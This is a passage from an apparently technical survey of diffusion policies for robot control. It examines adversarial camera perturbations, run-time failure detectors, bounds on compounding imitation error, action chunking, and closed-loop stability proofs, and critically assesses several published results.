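| Unaltered | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Random noise within the same limit | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Perturbation designed for this policy | 47% | 0% | 1% |
| Perturbation designed for a separately trained diffusion policy | 97% | 0% | 12% |
| Perturbation designed for a simpler imitation policy | 100% | 31% | 93% |

On the can and nut tasks, keeping the trained network secret would therefore offer little protection against someone who can train a similar one. Transfer from other kinds of policy was weaker and depended on the task.

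Chen and colleagues found that successful perturbations greatly alter the output of the image encoder, the part of the network that summarises the camera images. Every denoising step relies on that summary, so drawing a new random sample does not prevent these failures.

If the disturbance set includes every image change of up to 6.25 per cent per pixel, these results refute any claim that the policy always completes the task. A bound on the failure probability under ordinary camera noise could still hold, because random noise across more than 40,000 pixel values practically never forms the harmful pattern. Both studies measured only task success, so they do not show whether the policy is safe.

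Chen and colleagues also show that an unsuccessful search can be misleading. Under the same 3 per cent limit, one search method left the lifting policy's success rate at 100 per cent and so revealed no weakness, while another cut the rate to 2 per cent.

### Detectors that watch the policy

A run-time detector looks for signs of failure while the robot works. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a detector for diffusion policies that combines two checks. The first compares successive action chunks, which overlap in time. At each new decision, Sentinel samples many possible chunks and compares them with the previous batch over the time steps that both cover. If the policy keeps changing its plan, the differences add up and eventually cross a threshold. The second check covers policies that stall or confidently do the wrong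 thing. It uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress.

In a simulated box-closing task, Sentinel detected every failure but also raised an alarm in 13 per cent of successful runs. On tasks where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, the first check alone detected 44 per cent of failures and the combination detected 93 per cent. Agia and colleagues then tested it on a real robot pushing a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

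| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of action chunks | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Video check | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

A detector that catches ten failures out of ten could still miss a quarter of all failures, since the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 25.9 per cent. False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs and the detector raises an alarm in 13 per cent of successful runs, operators will see about 130 false alarms for each real failure.

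Sentinel's consistency check has a proven guarantee, but only about false alarms. Agia and colleagues set the threshold using the scores of successful runs, so that a new successful run from the same conditions triggers an alarm with at most a chosen probability. A detector that never raises an alarm would also satisfy this bound. They state that they have no guarantee of detecting failures, and that such a guarantee would require failed runs for calibration. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives a similar bound for a threshold that varies during the run, again only for successful runs.

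The bound on false alarms also depends on conditions staying the same. One of the detectors Agia and colleagues used for comparison reacts to unfamiliar images. It raised an alarm in 2 per cent of successful runs with familiar boxes and in all successful runs with boxes of new sizes. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this problem by training and calibrating a detector for conditions that differ from those of the original data.

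### Alarms that come too late

The detector that reacted to every unfamiliar box was also the fastest in that comparison, raising its alarm after 1.6 seconds on average. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a short detection time means little on its own, because a detector can achieve it by raising an alarm immediately in every run. Detection time is also usually measured from the start of the run, so it does not show whether the alarm came before any harm. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the average alarm time with the average time at which the failure began, which is more informative.

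Even an alarm at the onset of a failure can be too late. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Its consistency check compares each new action chunk with the last one, so it cannot react to anything in between. The video check is much slower. The model they used took 14 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 280 metres in that time. They therefore use the video check only for failures that do not need urgent intervention.

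In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to raise the alarm earlier. Their detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both recent observations look unfamiliar and the sampled actions are unusually scattered. It measures scatter by entropy instead of variance, because when a policy can pass an obstacle on either side, its actions have high variance even if nothing is wrong. In five simulated and real environments, FIPER was more accurate and faster than the earlier detectors they tested.

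Requiring both signals keeps false alarms down. If each signal alone has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, so does the combination, whereas a detector that reacts to either signal could reach 10 per cent. However, FIPER misses failures in which the policy produces wrong actions with little uncertainty. A stricter limit on false alarms can also delay or prevent detection, because it raises the threshold that a growing score must cross.

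An alarm prevents harm only if a safe response is still possible when it comes. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a car is 20 metres from an obstacle and moving too fast to stop in that distance, even on a dry road. The failure counts as detected, but the car still crashes.

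## How small imitation errors grow when the policy acts

A policy can also reach a dangerous state through many small errors, each too small to trigger an alarm. Each action changes the state the policy observes next, so a slight error now can lead to an unfamiliar observation and a larger error later. This is called compounding error. For some systems, researchers have proved how large the errors can grow and what prevents that growth.

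### Training error and execution error

Let $\pi^*$ be the expert, $\hat\pi$ the trained policy and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure the training error on states that the expert visits:

$$R_{\text{train}}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb E_{x_t\sim\text{expert}}\,\lVert\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

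The execution error is the extra cost when the policy acts and meets the states that its own actions produce:

$$R_{\text{exec}}=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\text{cost}]-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\text{cost}]$$

Suppose a robot arm should follow a straight line, and the policy's position command is always wrong by 1 millimetre on the expert's states. Let $d_t$ be the arm's distance from the line in millimetres. Each step multiplies this distance by a factor $a$ and adds 1 millimetre, so $d_{t+1}=a\,d_t+1$.

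| Effect of one step on an existing deviation | Deviation after 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% ($a=0.9$) | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Stays the same ($a=1$) | 100 mm | 200 mm |
| Grows by 5% ($a=1.05$) | 2.6 m | 346 m |

A real arm would hit something long before it was 346 metres off course. The training error is 1 millimetre per step in every row because the expert never leaves the line. The factor $a$ depends on the machine's physics and on how the policy reacts off the line, and the demonstrations contain no examples of such reactions.

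### Exponential error in a stable system

An engineer might expect a stable machine to keep $a$ below 1. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability, in which the effects of every disturbance die out exponentially. For any two starting states and any two sequences of commands,

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert,\qquad \rho<1$$

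They assume this holds both for the machine alone ("open loop") and for the machine under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic, and both its policy and the machine's response are smooth. The learner sees $n$ demonstrations but does not know the dynamics and cannot experiment.

Even so, they prove that there are families of such problems in which a low training error does not prevent a large execution error. A learner can bring the training error down to the order of $\epsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the function it has to estimate and $s$ is that function's smoothness. But for any learning method that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family has

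$$R_{\text{exec}}\ge c\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

A simple policy uses only the current state. Its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. $L$ and $M$ bound the slope and curvature of the average action, and $c$ does not depend on $H$ or $n$. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A companion theorem shows that the probability of the large error stays above a fixed constant, so the error isn't confined to rare runs, although the expert's cost is always zero.

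The bound also covers offline reinforcement learning because it depends only on the kind of policy training produces. If the dynamics were known, a learner could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the machine stable.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof rests on two systems that no one could tell apart from the demonstrations. In both, the state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and the next state is $A_ix+u$. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the matrices are

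$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.3\\-0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.95&0.3\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

With no command, both systems settle at zero. Near zero, the demonstrations contain only states with $p=0$. In those states, both experts give the same command, which cancels the influence of $q$ on $p$. A policy that copies this command removes the coupling that kept $p$ from growing in the first system.

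Only the policy's own reaction to $p$ remains. Near zero, a smooth policy reacts almost linearly, with a command of about $a\,p$. One step therefore multiplies $p$ by $1.2+a$ in the first system and by $-0.95+a$ in the second. These factors differ by 2.15 for every $a$, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, as stability in both systems requires. One of the systems therefore multiplies the size of $p$ by at least 1.075 at each step, or by at least about 1,400 over 100 steps.

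A small error in $p$ is enough to start this growth. The construction creates this error by starting some episodes in another region, where the expert's command is a complicated function that the learner can only estimate. The policy could avoid the instability by not copying the expert near zero, but it would then have the error $1/(ML^2)$ in the bound.

The theorem rules out a general proof of safe imitation that relies only on a stable machine, a smooth policy and a low training error. It does not imply that small imitation errors will grow on a particular robot arm.

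### How diffusion and action chunks can escape

Simchowitz and colleagues use a one-dimensional example, $x'=\xi\rho x+u$, where $\rho>1$ and the sign $\xi$ is unknown, to explain how policies can avoid the bound. When $\rho=1.1$, a policy that alternates between the commands $-1.1x$ and $+1.1x$ reaches zero in at most two steps, whichever sign is correct. A policy with memory could infer the sign from the effect of its first command.

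A random policy can choose between the same two commands with equal probability. At each step, the deviation has a 50 per cent chance of falling to zero and is otherwise multiplied by 2.2. After ten steps, the deviation is zero in all but about one run in 1,000. In that run it is about 2,700 times its original size, so the policy does well in most runs but cannot satisfy a worst-case guarantee.

A diffusion policy can represent this behaviour because the shape of its action distribution can change with the state, but training won't necessarily produce it. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a weaker lower bound, on a measure that emphasises large costs, for a broad class of stochastic policies with smooth average actions. This bound either grows exponentially with the horizon or falls more slowly than the training error as demonstrations are added.

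Action chunking avoids this error growth for another reason. While a chunk runs, the policy does not react to the current state, so it cannot amplify a deviation, and the deviation shrinks if the machine is stable.

In a simulation of the constructed system, a policy trained by ordinary imitation with a squared-error loss drifted far from the expert. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy because the system is stable when left alone. For ordinary imitation, the execution cost rose during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell.

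Standard benchmarks show a similar gap between imitation error and performance when the policy acts. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow-matching policies with regression policies that used the same network architectures. On a task that requires hanging a tool precisely, flow matching succeeded in 78 per cent of runs and regression in 58 per cent, although both kinds of policy had the same error on held-out demonstrations.

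Pan and colleagues attribute that advantage to training with noise and refining the action in several supervised steps. Random choice doesn't seem to explain it, since the flow policy still succeeded in 78 per cent of runs when they fixed its starting noise at zero, compared with 80 per cent with random noise.

### Unstable machines

A quadcopter without an inner stabilising controller tips over if its motors receive fixed commands. For machines that are unstable in this sense, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of

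$$R_{\text{exec}}\ge c\,\min\{2^{H}\epsilon_n,\ 1\}$$

The theorem applies to every learning method that uses only expert demonstrations and every type of policy, including diffusion policies, policies that output action chunks, and policies with memory. Waiting no longer helps, because a deviation grows while a chunk runs. Trying different reactions can still work in one dimension, but the theorem uses systems with many dimensions. For 100 steps, its construction needs at least 43 state variables, so the theorem does not cover every small unstable machine.

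The remedy is to change the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation avoids exponential error if the expert's states are spread out widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) suggests a practical way to collect such data. The machine executes the expert's command plus random noise, but the data set records only the command. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, and the expert's next commands show how to recover.

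The method adds noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations but leaves others noise-free, because noisy runs alone drift away from the path the policy should learn. In two simulated locomotion tasks, it performed about as well as, or better than, methods that require repeated corrections from the expert. On a real road, however, adding noise to a driver's steering is itself risky.

### How long a chunk has to be

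For stable machines, Zhang and colleagues turn the benefit of action chunks into a positive theorem. If the executed chunk is longer than

$$\ell^*=\frac{\log\big(\mathrm{poly}(L,C)\big)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

the squared distance from the expert's trajectory is at most a constant times the squared training error, however long the episode lasts. Here $L$ limits how sharply the policy reacts to the state, and $C$ and $\rho$ describe the machine's stability. They also assume that the policy's chunks match what some stable combination of policy and machine would produce.

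As a rough illustration, suppose each new plan multiplies a deviation by up to 5, and the deviation then shrinks by 10 per cent per step. After 16 steps it has shrunk by a factor of 5.4, so it is smaller than before the policy replanned. If the policy predicted 16 actions but executed only one before replanning, the deviation could still grow.

Robot arms that receive position commands often meet the stability condition, because a fast inner controller pulls the arm towards each target. Longer action chunks can then limit compounding error, but they also make the robot slower to react, so the chunks needed to limit error may be too long for the robot to avoid moving obstacles.

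Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, weaken the stability assumption. In their model, a deviation in the state need not shrink by itself, but one step of the machine's dynamics cannot enlarge it. A policy that reacts to the current state can still have an error of order $2^H\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the training error. With chunks of $k$ actions, the upper bound is of order

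$$(k+1)^{H/k}\,\epsilon$$

For 100 steps, the factor falls from about $10^{30}$ to 26 billion with $k=10$ and to 2,601 with $k=50$. The exponential growth is slower, but a guarantee with a factor this large is still of little use. If the machine moves to each commanded position, the factors are much smaller, of order $H^2$ without chunks and $H^2/k$ with them.

The same bounds hold for a policy that chooses a new action at every step from an observation $k$ steps old. Lazzati and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit of chunking to the older observation, which contains less accumulated error, rather than to the smaller number of decisions. Their tests of diffusion policies partly support this. On 90 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 69 per cent for single actions, 89 per cent for chunks and 94 per cent for delayed observations. On the tool-hanging task, the rates were 28,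 75 and 52 per cent, so delay explains only part of chunking's benefit on that task.

### Do deviations shrink in practice?

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested that assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added an error of the policy's typical size to one action and measured the deviation over the next 24 steps. He classed a state as stable if the deviation, according to the fitted trend, clearly shrank by at least half over those steps, and as unstable if it at least doubled.

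When the remaining actions stayed fixed, at most 5.5 per cent of states were stable in any task, while 3 to 31 per cent were unstable. The rest were neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable. Over the first eight steps, 40 to 85 per cent of states were unstable. Deviations typically grew quickly and then levelled off.

This pattern matches neither the steady decay in Zhang and colleagues' theorem nor the unlimited growth in the worst-case constructions. The definition of stability allows errors to grow temporarily by the factor $C$, so the early rise alone does not rule out stability. The lack of clear decay after 24 steps is harder to reconcile with a useful value of $\rho$.

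Replanning at every step did not reliably correct the deviation either. It often stopped the deviation from clearly growing, but only 3 to 88 of the tested states per task counted as stable. Goyal suggests explicitly training policies on disturbed states and the actions that recover from them.

### A positive result for diffusion policies

Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, prove an upper bound on compounding error by adding feedback inside each chunk. Their diffusion model generates a sequence of small controllers of the form

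$$u=\bar u+K(x-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ is a planned state, $\bar u$ is the command for that state, and $K$ is a matrix that determines how to correct a deviation. If wind pushes a quadcopter away from $\bar x$, the correction takes effect at the next time step, before the diffusion model runs again. Engineers can compute $K$ along each demonstration if they have an accurate enough model of the dynamics. The proof assumes that these controllers make small deviations shrink, that the policy observes the full state, and that the dynamics are smooth. Sudden contact between a gripper and an object violates the smoothness assumption.

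The expert may pass an obstacle on either side, so a tiny change in position can switch the demonstrated route from left to right. Such jumps would break the proof, so Block and colleagues smooth them out by adding Gaussian noise to the observations while leaving the demonstrated actions unchanged. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a single observed state, moving the state by a distance $r$ changes the probability of any set of actions by at most $r/(2\sigma)$. If $r$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the change is at most 5 percentage points.

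Many practitioners add such noise only during training. The network then learns which actions the expert might have taken in any of the states that could have produced a noisy observation. Clean observations during execution would follow a different distribution from the training data, so Block and colleagues add the same noise during execution too. At each time step, the states and actions then have nearly the same distribution as the expert's, although a single run may switch between demonstrated routes.

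In a simulation of a two-dimensional quadcopter, a policy trained on one demonstration with feedback matrices and added noise outperformed one trained on ten demonstrations without either. The single-demonstration results varied considerably between training runs.

### From training loss to the error of a sampled action

The theorem needs a limit on the error of the sampled actions, but diffusion training only minimises the error of predicted noise. The two are linked by the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. For the noisy chunk $A^k$, the best prediction of the noise determines the score exactly:

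$$\nabla_{A^k}\log q_k(A^k\mid o)=-\frac{\mathbb E[\varepsilon\mid A^k,o]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}$$

Block and colleagues draw on earlier proofs that a sampler with a small mean squared score error produces a distribution close to the correct one. The factors that convert score error into distribution error grow polynomially with the dimension. These proofs link training error to errors in the policy's actions, and the feedback controllers link action errors to errors in the trajectory.

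An engineer cannot calculate the score error from the training loss alone, because the error depends on how far the loss is above its minimum, and that minimum is unknown for real demonstrations. Even a perfect network has a positive loss, because the noise cannot be determined exactly from the noisy action.

### How accurate the policy would have to be

Let $W_h$ be the average distance between the policy's and the expert's controllers for chunk $h$, with the random draws of the two paired so as to make that average as small as possible. This is called the Wasserstein distance. Block and colleagues bound the probability that the two trajectories differ by more than $\varepsilon$, which here denotes a tolerance instead of noise:

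$$P(\text{difference}>\varepsilon)\ \le\ \text{constant}\times\left(H\varepsilon+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E[W_h]\right)$$

$H$ now counts chunks, and the average is over the expert's observations. With $\varepsilon$ and the total action error fixed, the bound grows linearly with $H$ rather than exponentially, but the required accuracy is still extremely high.

Set all constants to one, let $H=100$, and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.001. If every chunk has the same error $W$, the condition is

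$$100\,\varepsilon+\frac{100\,W}{\varepsilon^2}\le0.001$$

The choice of $\varepsilon$ that allows the largest $W$ is about $6.7\times10^{-6}$, which gives

$$W\le\frac{4\,(0.001)^3}{27\,(100)^3}\approx1.5\times10^{-16}$$

Standard 64-bit numbers near 1 are about $2.2\times10^{-16}$ apart, so ordinary computer arithmetic could barely represent such a small error. Lowering the bound tenfold would require an error 1,000 times smaller. The calculation also understates how small the error must be, since the true constants depend on the machine's stability and the formal bound has further factors that grow with the state's dimension.

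Block and colleagues show that their proof method is essentially as tight as possible in the worst case, though the step that uses the Wasserstein distance may be loose. A real policy could stay much closer to the expert than the bound implies, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

The formal result also applies to each time step separately, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. Block and colleagues prove a bound for the whole run under further conditions, one of which is that the expert's choices depend only on recent states.

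### Closeness to an expert is not safety

Even perfect imitation leaves the expert's own failures in place. If a human driver brakes too late on ice, a policy that copies the driver exactly has $W_h=0$ and hits the same obstacles. At any given time step,

$$P(\text{policy unsafe})\le P(\text{expert unsafe or within }\varepsilon\text{ of unsafe})+P(\text{difference}>\varepsilon)$$

If the expert comes that close to a collision in 1 per cent of cases, the inequality guarantees only that the policy's collision probability is at most 1.1 per cent, even if the imitation bound is 0.001. The inequality also assumes that the policy and the expert start from the same distribution of states and operate under the same dynamics.

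A small average distance, like a low training loss, can also hide a rare large error. If commands range from 0 for no braking to 1 for full braking, a policy with an average error of 0.001 might be exact in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and release the brake completely in the remaining one, when it should have braked fully.

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ in Block and colleagues' bound accounts for a policy whose error is small on average but occasionally large. If the average error is $W$, the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon^2$ is at most $W/\varepsilon^2$, so $W$ must be much smaller than $\varepsilon^2$ to guarantee that such errors are rare. Ruling them out completely would require a bound on the largest error over all observations and random draws, which neither the training loss nor the score error provides.

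## Stability of a system controlled by a diffusion policy

A robot arm is stable if it settles at the position it should hold and returns there after a push. This differs from a limit on imitation error, which keeps a machine near the expert's path. With a diffusion policy, both the denoising inside the computer and the motion of the machine have to settle, and a proof that the denoising settles does not necessarily show that the motion does.

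### Convergence, bounded fluctuation and contraction

To prove asymptotic stability, which requires the system to converge to its target, engineers look for a Lyapunov function $V$ that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) states the standard theorem that, for a system without disturbances, the target is asymptotically stable if $V$ grows with the distance from the target and falls at every step. For the system $x'=0.5x$, the function $V=x^2$ works because each step cuts $V$ to a quarter of its previous value.

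Random disturbances usually rule out convergence to a point. Consider

$$x'=0.5x+0.1w$$

where $w$ is a new standard Gaussian number at each step. The average value of $V=x^2$ after one step is $0.25V(x)+0.01$, so $V$ falls on average only while it is above 0.0133. From any start, the mean squared distance settles at that value, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.115. This system is mean-square stable, in the sense that suits persistent noise: the mean squared distance settles at a finite level. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) uses the continuous-time version of this inequality, called a Foster–Lyapunov condition, to analyse whether a noisy closed loop stays bounded and has a steady long-run distribution.

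Walls at 0.6 and −0.6 are 5.2 standard deviations from zero, so $x$ is beyond one of them about twice in ten million steps on average, or twice in 12 days at ten steps per second. Moving the walls further out makes collisions rarer but never impossible, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. If the noise stays between −3 and 3, a system that starts between the walls never passes them, since $0.5\times0.6+0.1\times3=0.6$. This worst-case guarantee depends on the limit on the noise, which Gaussian noise exceeds in 0.27 per cent of steps.

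Contraction compares two trajectories with each other and needs no target. A system is contracting if, for some constants $c$ and $\eta>0$,

$$\lVert x_t-\tilde x_t\rVert\le c\,e^{-\eta t}\lVert x_0-\tilde x_0\rVert$$

for any two starting states $x_0$ and $\tilde x_0$. Two copies of the noisy system above that receive the same noise halve their difference at every step, although neither ever comes to rest.

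Proofs often assume contraction only for the machine and its low-level controller. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026), for example, assumes that one step multiplies the difference between two states by at most $\lambda$ and adds at most $B$ times the difference between the commands, plus a constant. This assumption applies however the commands are chosen, so it leaves out how the policy reacts to the state. That reaction can make deviations grow even if the machine alone is stable, as in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction.

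### Making the denoising stable

Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, apply contraction to the denoising itself. They hold the observation $s$ fixed and write the sampling process as a differential equation without added noise:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=f(t)\,a+h(t)\,\varepsilon_\theta(a,s,t)$$

Here $a$ is the partly denoised action, and the noise schedule determines $f$ and $h$. Nearby samples move together if the matrix

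$$J=f(t)\,I+h(t)\,\frac{\partial\varepsilon_\theta}{\partial a}$$

has a symmetric part with only negative eigenvalues, with time measured in the direction of sampling. Training can change only the network's derivative, so Abyaneh and colleagues add a penalty on that derivative to the usual loss. Contraction then dampens errors from the network and from the finite number of denoising steps.

Strict contraction everywhere would conflict with the main attraction of diffusion policies, their ability to represent several distinct actions. If a policy can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, some pairs of almost identical noise samples must end up on different sides, and contraction prevents them from separating. Abyaneh and colleagues therefore aim for local contraction and warn that too strong a penalty can merge distinct actions.

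Performance improved unevenly in their experiments. On a set of offline reinforcement learning tasks, the average score rose from 61.2 for the method they built on to 65.7. On eight simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rate of the best network type rose from 88 to 90 per cent, but on the image-based version of the nut-fitting task the success rate fell from 88 to 82 per cent. The advantage was larger when they trained on a tenth of the data. On a real robot arm, with 20 runs per task, the policy solved three of four tasks.

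Convergence of the denoising does not guarantee that the machine is stable. Suppose a machine obeys $\dot x=2x+u$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$, and the denoising turns every noise sample into exactly $u=-x$. The denoising converges perfectly, but $\dot x=x$, so the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per unit of time. The machine's stability depends on how the action changes with the observation, and Abyaneh and colleagues leave the network's sensitivity to the state for future work.

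Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Guidance*, also prove stability for the generative process. Their $V$ is an energy that measures how undesirable a sample is, for example the negative of a plan's predicted reward. Whenever $V$ would not fall fast enough during sampling, a formula gives a correction along its gradient. With the strongest of the guidance methods they tested, the average score on simulated locomotion rose from 71.0 to 76.2. The correction can distort the distribution that the model should sample from. The proof does not include the walking robot, and it concerns convergence over unlimited time, whereas a sampler stops at a fixed time.

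### Coupling the denoising to the machine

Lauzier, Girard and Ferland (2025), in *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies*, put both processes into one set of equations. They want the machine to act after a single denoising step, so the command is still changing while the machine moves. The machine obeys $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, and the expert's commands have a Gaussian distribution around $-Kx$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The score of that distribution pulls the command towards $-Kx$ at a rate of $1/\sigma^2$:

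$$\begin{pmatrix}\dot x\\ \dot u\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\-K/\sigma^2&-1/\sigma^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\u\end{pmatrix}$$

The two eigenvalues of this matrix add up to its trace and multiply to its determinant. Both have negative real parts, so that $x$ and $u$ decay to zero, exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive:

$$A-\frac1{\sigma^2}<0,\qquad \frac{BK-A}{\sigma^2}>0$$

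The determinant condition requires $A-BK<0$, so the expert itself must stabilise the machine. If $A>0$, the machine is unstable when left alone, and the trace condition requires $\sigma<1/\sqrt A$. If $A<0$, the trace is always negative.

When $A=2$, $B=1$ and $K=3$, the expert stabilises the system because $A-BK=-1$, but the diffusion policy does so only if $\sigma$ is below 0.707. With $\sigma=0.6$, the trace is −0.78 and the state oscillates around zero, with each swing 22 per cent as large as the one a cycle earlier. With $\sigma=0.8$, the trace is +0.44 and the swings triple in size every cycle. The expert's average command is the same in both cases. The outcomes differ because the command takes a time of about $\sigma^2$ to catch up with the state, which is 0.36 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. Without control, a deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 in a time of 0.5.

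Faster denoising relaxes the condition. If $\alpha$ units of denoising time pass per unit of machine time and $g$ is the diffusion coefficient, the condition becomes $\sigma<g\sqrt{\alpha/A}$. With $g=1$ and $\alpha=10$, the upper limit on $\sigma$ rises from 0.71 to 2.24. Lauzier and colleagues point out that real denoising is often slower than the machine, especially with camera images, and that their bounds assume enough time for the computation.

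### What the scalar condition leaves out

The derivation drops two terms of the denoising equation. One is the random noise, which Lauzier and colleagues expect to affect their stability bounds. Noise of a fixed size does not move the threshold in a linear system, but below the threshold the state now fluctuates instead of converging. If the noise enters $\dot u$ with unit strength, the long-run variance of $x$ in the example is

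$$\frac{1}{2\left(\frac1{\sigma^2}-2\right)\frac1{\sigma^2}}$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.48 for $\sigma=0.6$ and 2.45 for $\sigma=0.7$. Both cases satisfy the condition, but a machine with two units of clearance would regularly collide with something at $\sigma=0.7$.

The other missing term is the drift, the part of the equation that does not involve the score. Lauzier and colleagues state that it only shifts the solution and does not affect stability. That is true of a constant drift, but in the usual diffusion process, as in Abyaneh and colleagues' equation, the drift is proportional to the action, so it changes the matrix. During denoising it enlarges the action, reversing the shrinking applied in training. With $g=1$ the term is $+0.5u$, the trace becomes $2.5-1/\sigma^2$, and the limit on $\sigma$ drops from 0.707 to 0.632. Adding the drift therefore makes a stable policy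 with $\sigma=0.65$ unstable. With the opposite sign, the drift would stabilise the machine even at $\sigma=0.8$.

The extension to several dimensions also has a gap, because Lauzier and colleagues replace the trace and determinant conditions with conditions on the symmetric parts of two matrices, which do not account for rotation. In a counterexample, the machine has two state variables, each with $A=2$ and its own command, and the expert's path spirals into the target as $\dot x_1=-x_1-x_2$ and $\dot x_2=x_1-x_2$. With $\sigma=0.6$ their conditions hold, but the coupled system spirals outwards and grows by about 47 per cent per unit of time. Their derivation also inverts $B$, so it applies only to systems with as many independent commands as state variables, which excludes cars and quadcopters.

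The scalar condition is therefore best read as a warning about delay in a simplified model. Lauzier and colleagues did not test it on a trained diffusion policy.

### Tolerating a small region where the function rises

Realistic machines are nonlinear, and for them researchers often train a neural network to serve as $V$. Cheng, Tang and Yang do this in S²Diff, a method they introduced in *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025). Their $V$ is zero at the target, at most $c$ in the safe set and above $c$ in unsafe states. If it always falls, a machine that starts in the safe set can never leave it. (A control barrier function enforces safety in a similar way but does not require convergence to a target.)

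S²Diff denoises whole sequences of states and commands without a trained denoising network. It computes each denoising step from many candidates simulated with a known model of the machine, giving more weight to those that perform well on the control objective, stay below $c$ and make $V$ fall. It then trains a better $V$ on the resulting trajectories and repeats the cycle.

Cheng and colleagues note that finite data cannot ensure that a learned $V$ falls at every state. They rely instead on a result from *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (2018): if $V$ falls everywhere except in a region of small enough volume, trajectories still converge to a small set around the target, because they leave the bad region before $V$ can rise much. For a machine with $n$ state variables and a bad region of volume below $\epsilon$, S²Diff's theorem is

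$$V(x_t)\le e^{-\lambda_1 t}\,V(x_0)+M\epsilon^{1/n}$$

with positive constants $\lambda_1$ and $M$. The exponent $1/n$ makes the last term shrink very slowly. For the largest test system, an F-16 aircraft with 16 state variables, halving it requires a bad region 65,536 times smaller.

Even if the theorem holds, it does not quite guarantee safety. A machine that starts at the edge of the safe set has $V(x_0)=c$, and the bound allows $V$ to reach $c+M\epsilon^{1/n}$, which is outside the safe set.

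The proof assumes only that *some* allowed command makes $V$ fall fast enough outside the bad region, but its conclusion is about the commands S²Diff samples, which may be different ones. It also assumes that the command varies smoothly with the state, which is false where the sampler switches from one side of an obstacle to the other. The appendix version also requires the bad region to be invariant, meaning that a trajectory inside it never leaves, but the main text omits this condition.

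The theorem is stated to hold with probability one despite random noise, but the proof does not establish this. Cheng and colleagues bound the accumulated change in $V$ over $N$ steps, with an allowance of $\sqrt{N\log N}$ times the largest possible single change, or about 300 such changes for 10,000 steps. They then conclude that $V$ falls at every step from some point on, which does not follow from a bound on a sum. For example, in the system $x'=0.5x+0.1w$, $V$ falls on average whenever it is large, but it still rises at infinitely many steps.

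Cheng and colleagues ran each controller from 20 starting states on four simulated tasks with safety requirements, and the performance results were encouraging.

| Controller | Average safety rate | Average final distance from target (seven tasks) | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²Diff | 98.75% | 0.226 | 46 ms |
| Step-by-step optimisation with a learned $V$ | 78.75% | 0.384 | 10 ms |
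| Diffusion without a learned $V$ | 73.75% | 0.954 | 123 ms |
| Model predictive control | 66.25% | 0.501 | 250 ms |

S²Diff was unsafe in one of the 80 runs, on the two-dimensional quadcopter task. Twenty starts per task are far too few to measure rare failures. The results also depend on tuning. On a simulated landing task, weakening the preference for a decreasing $V$ reduced the safety rate from 100 to 35 per cent.

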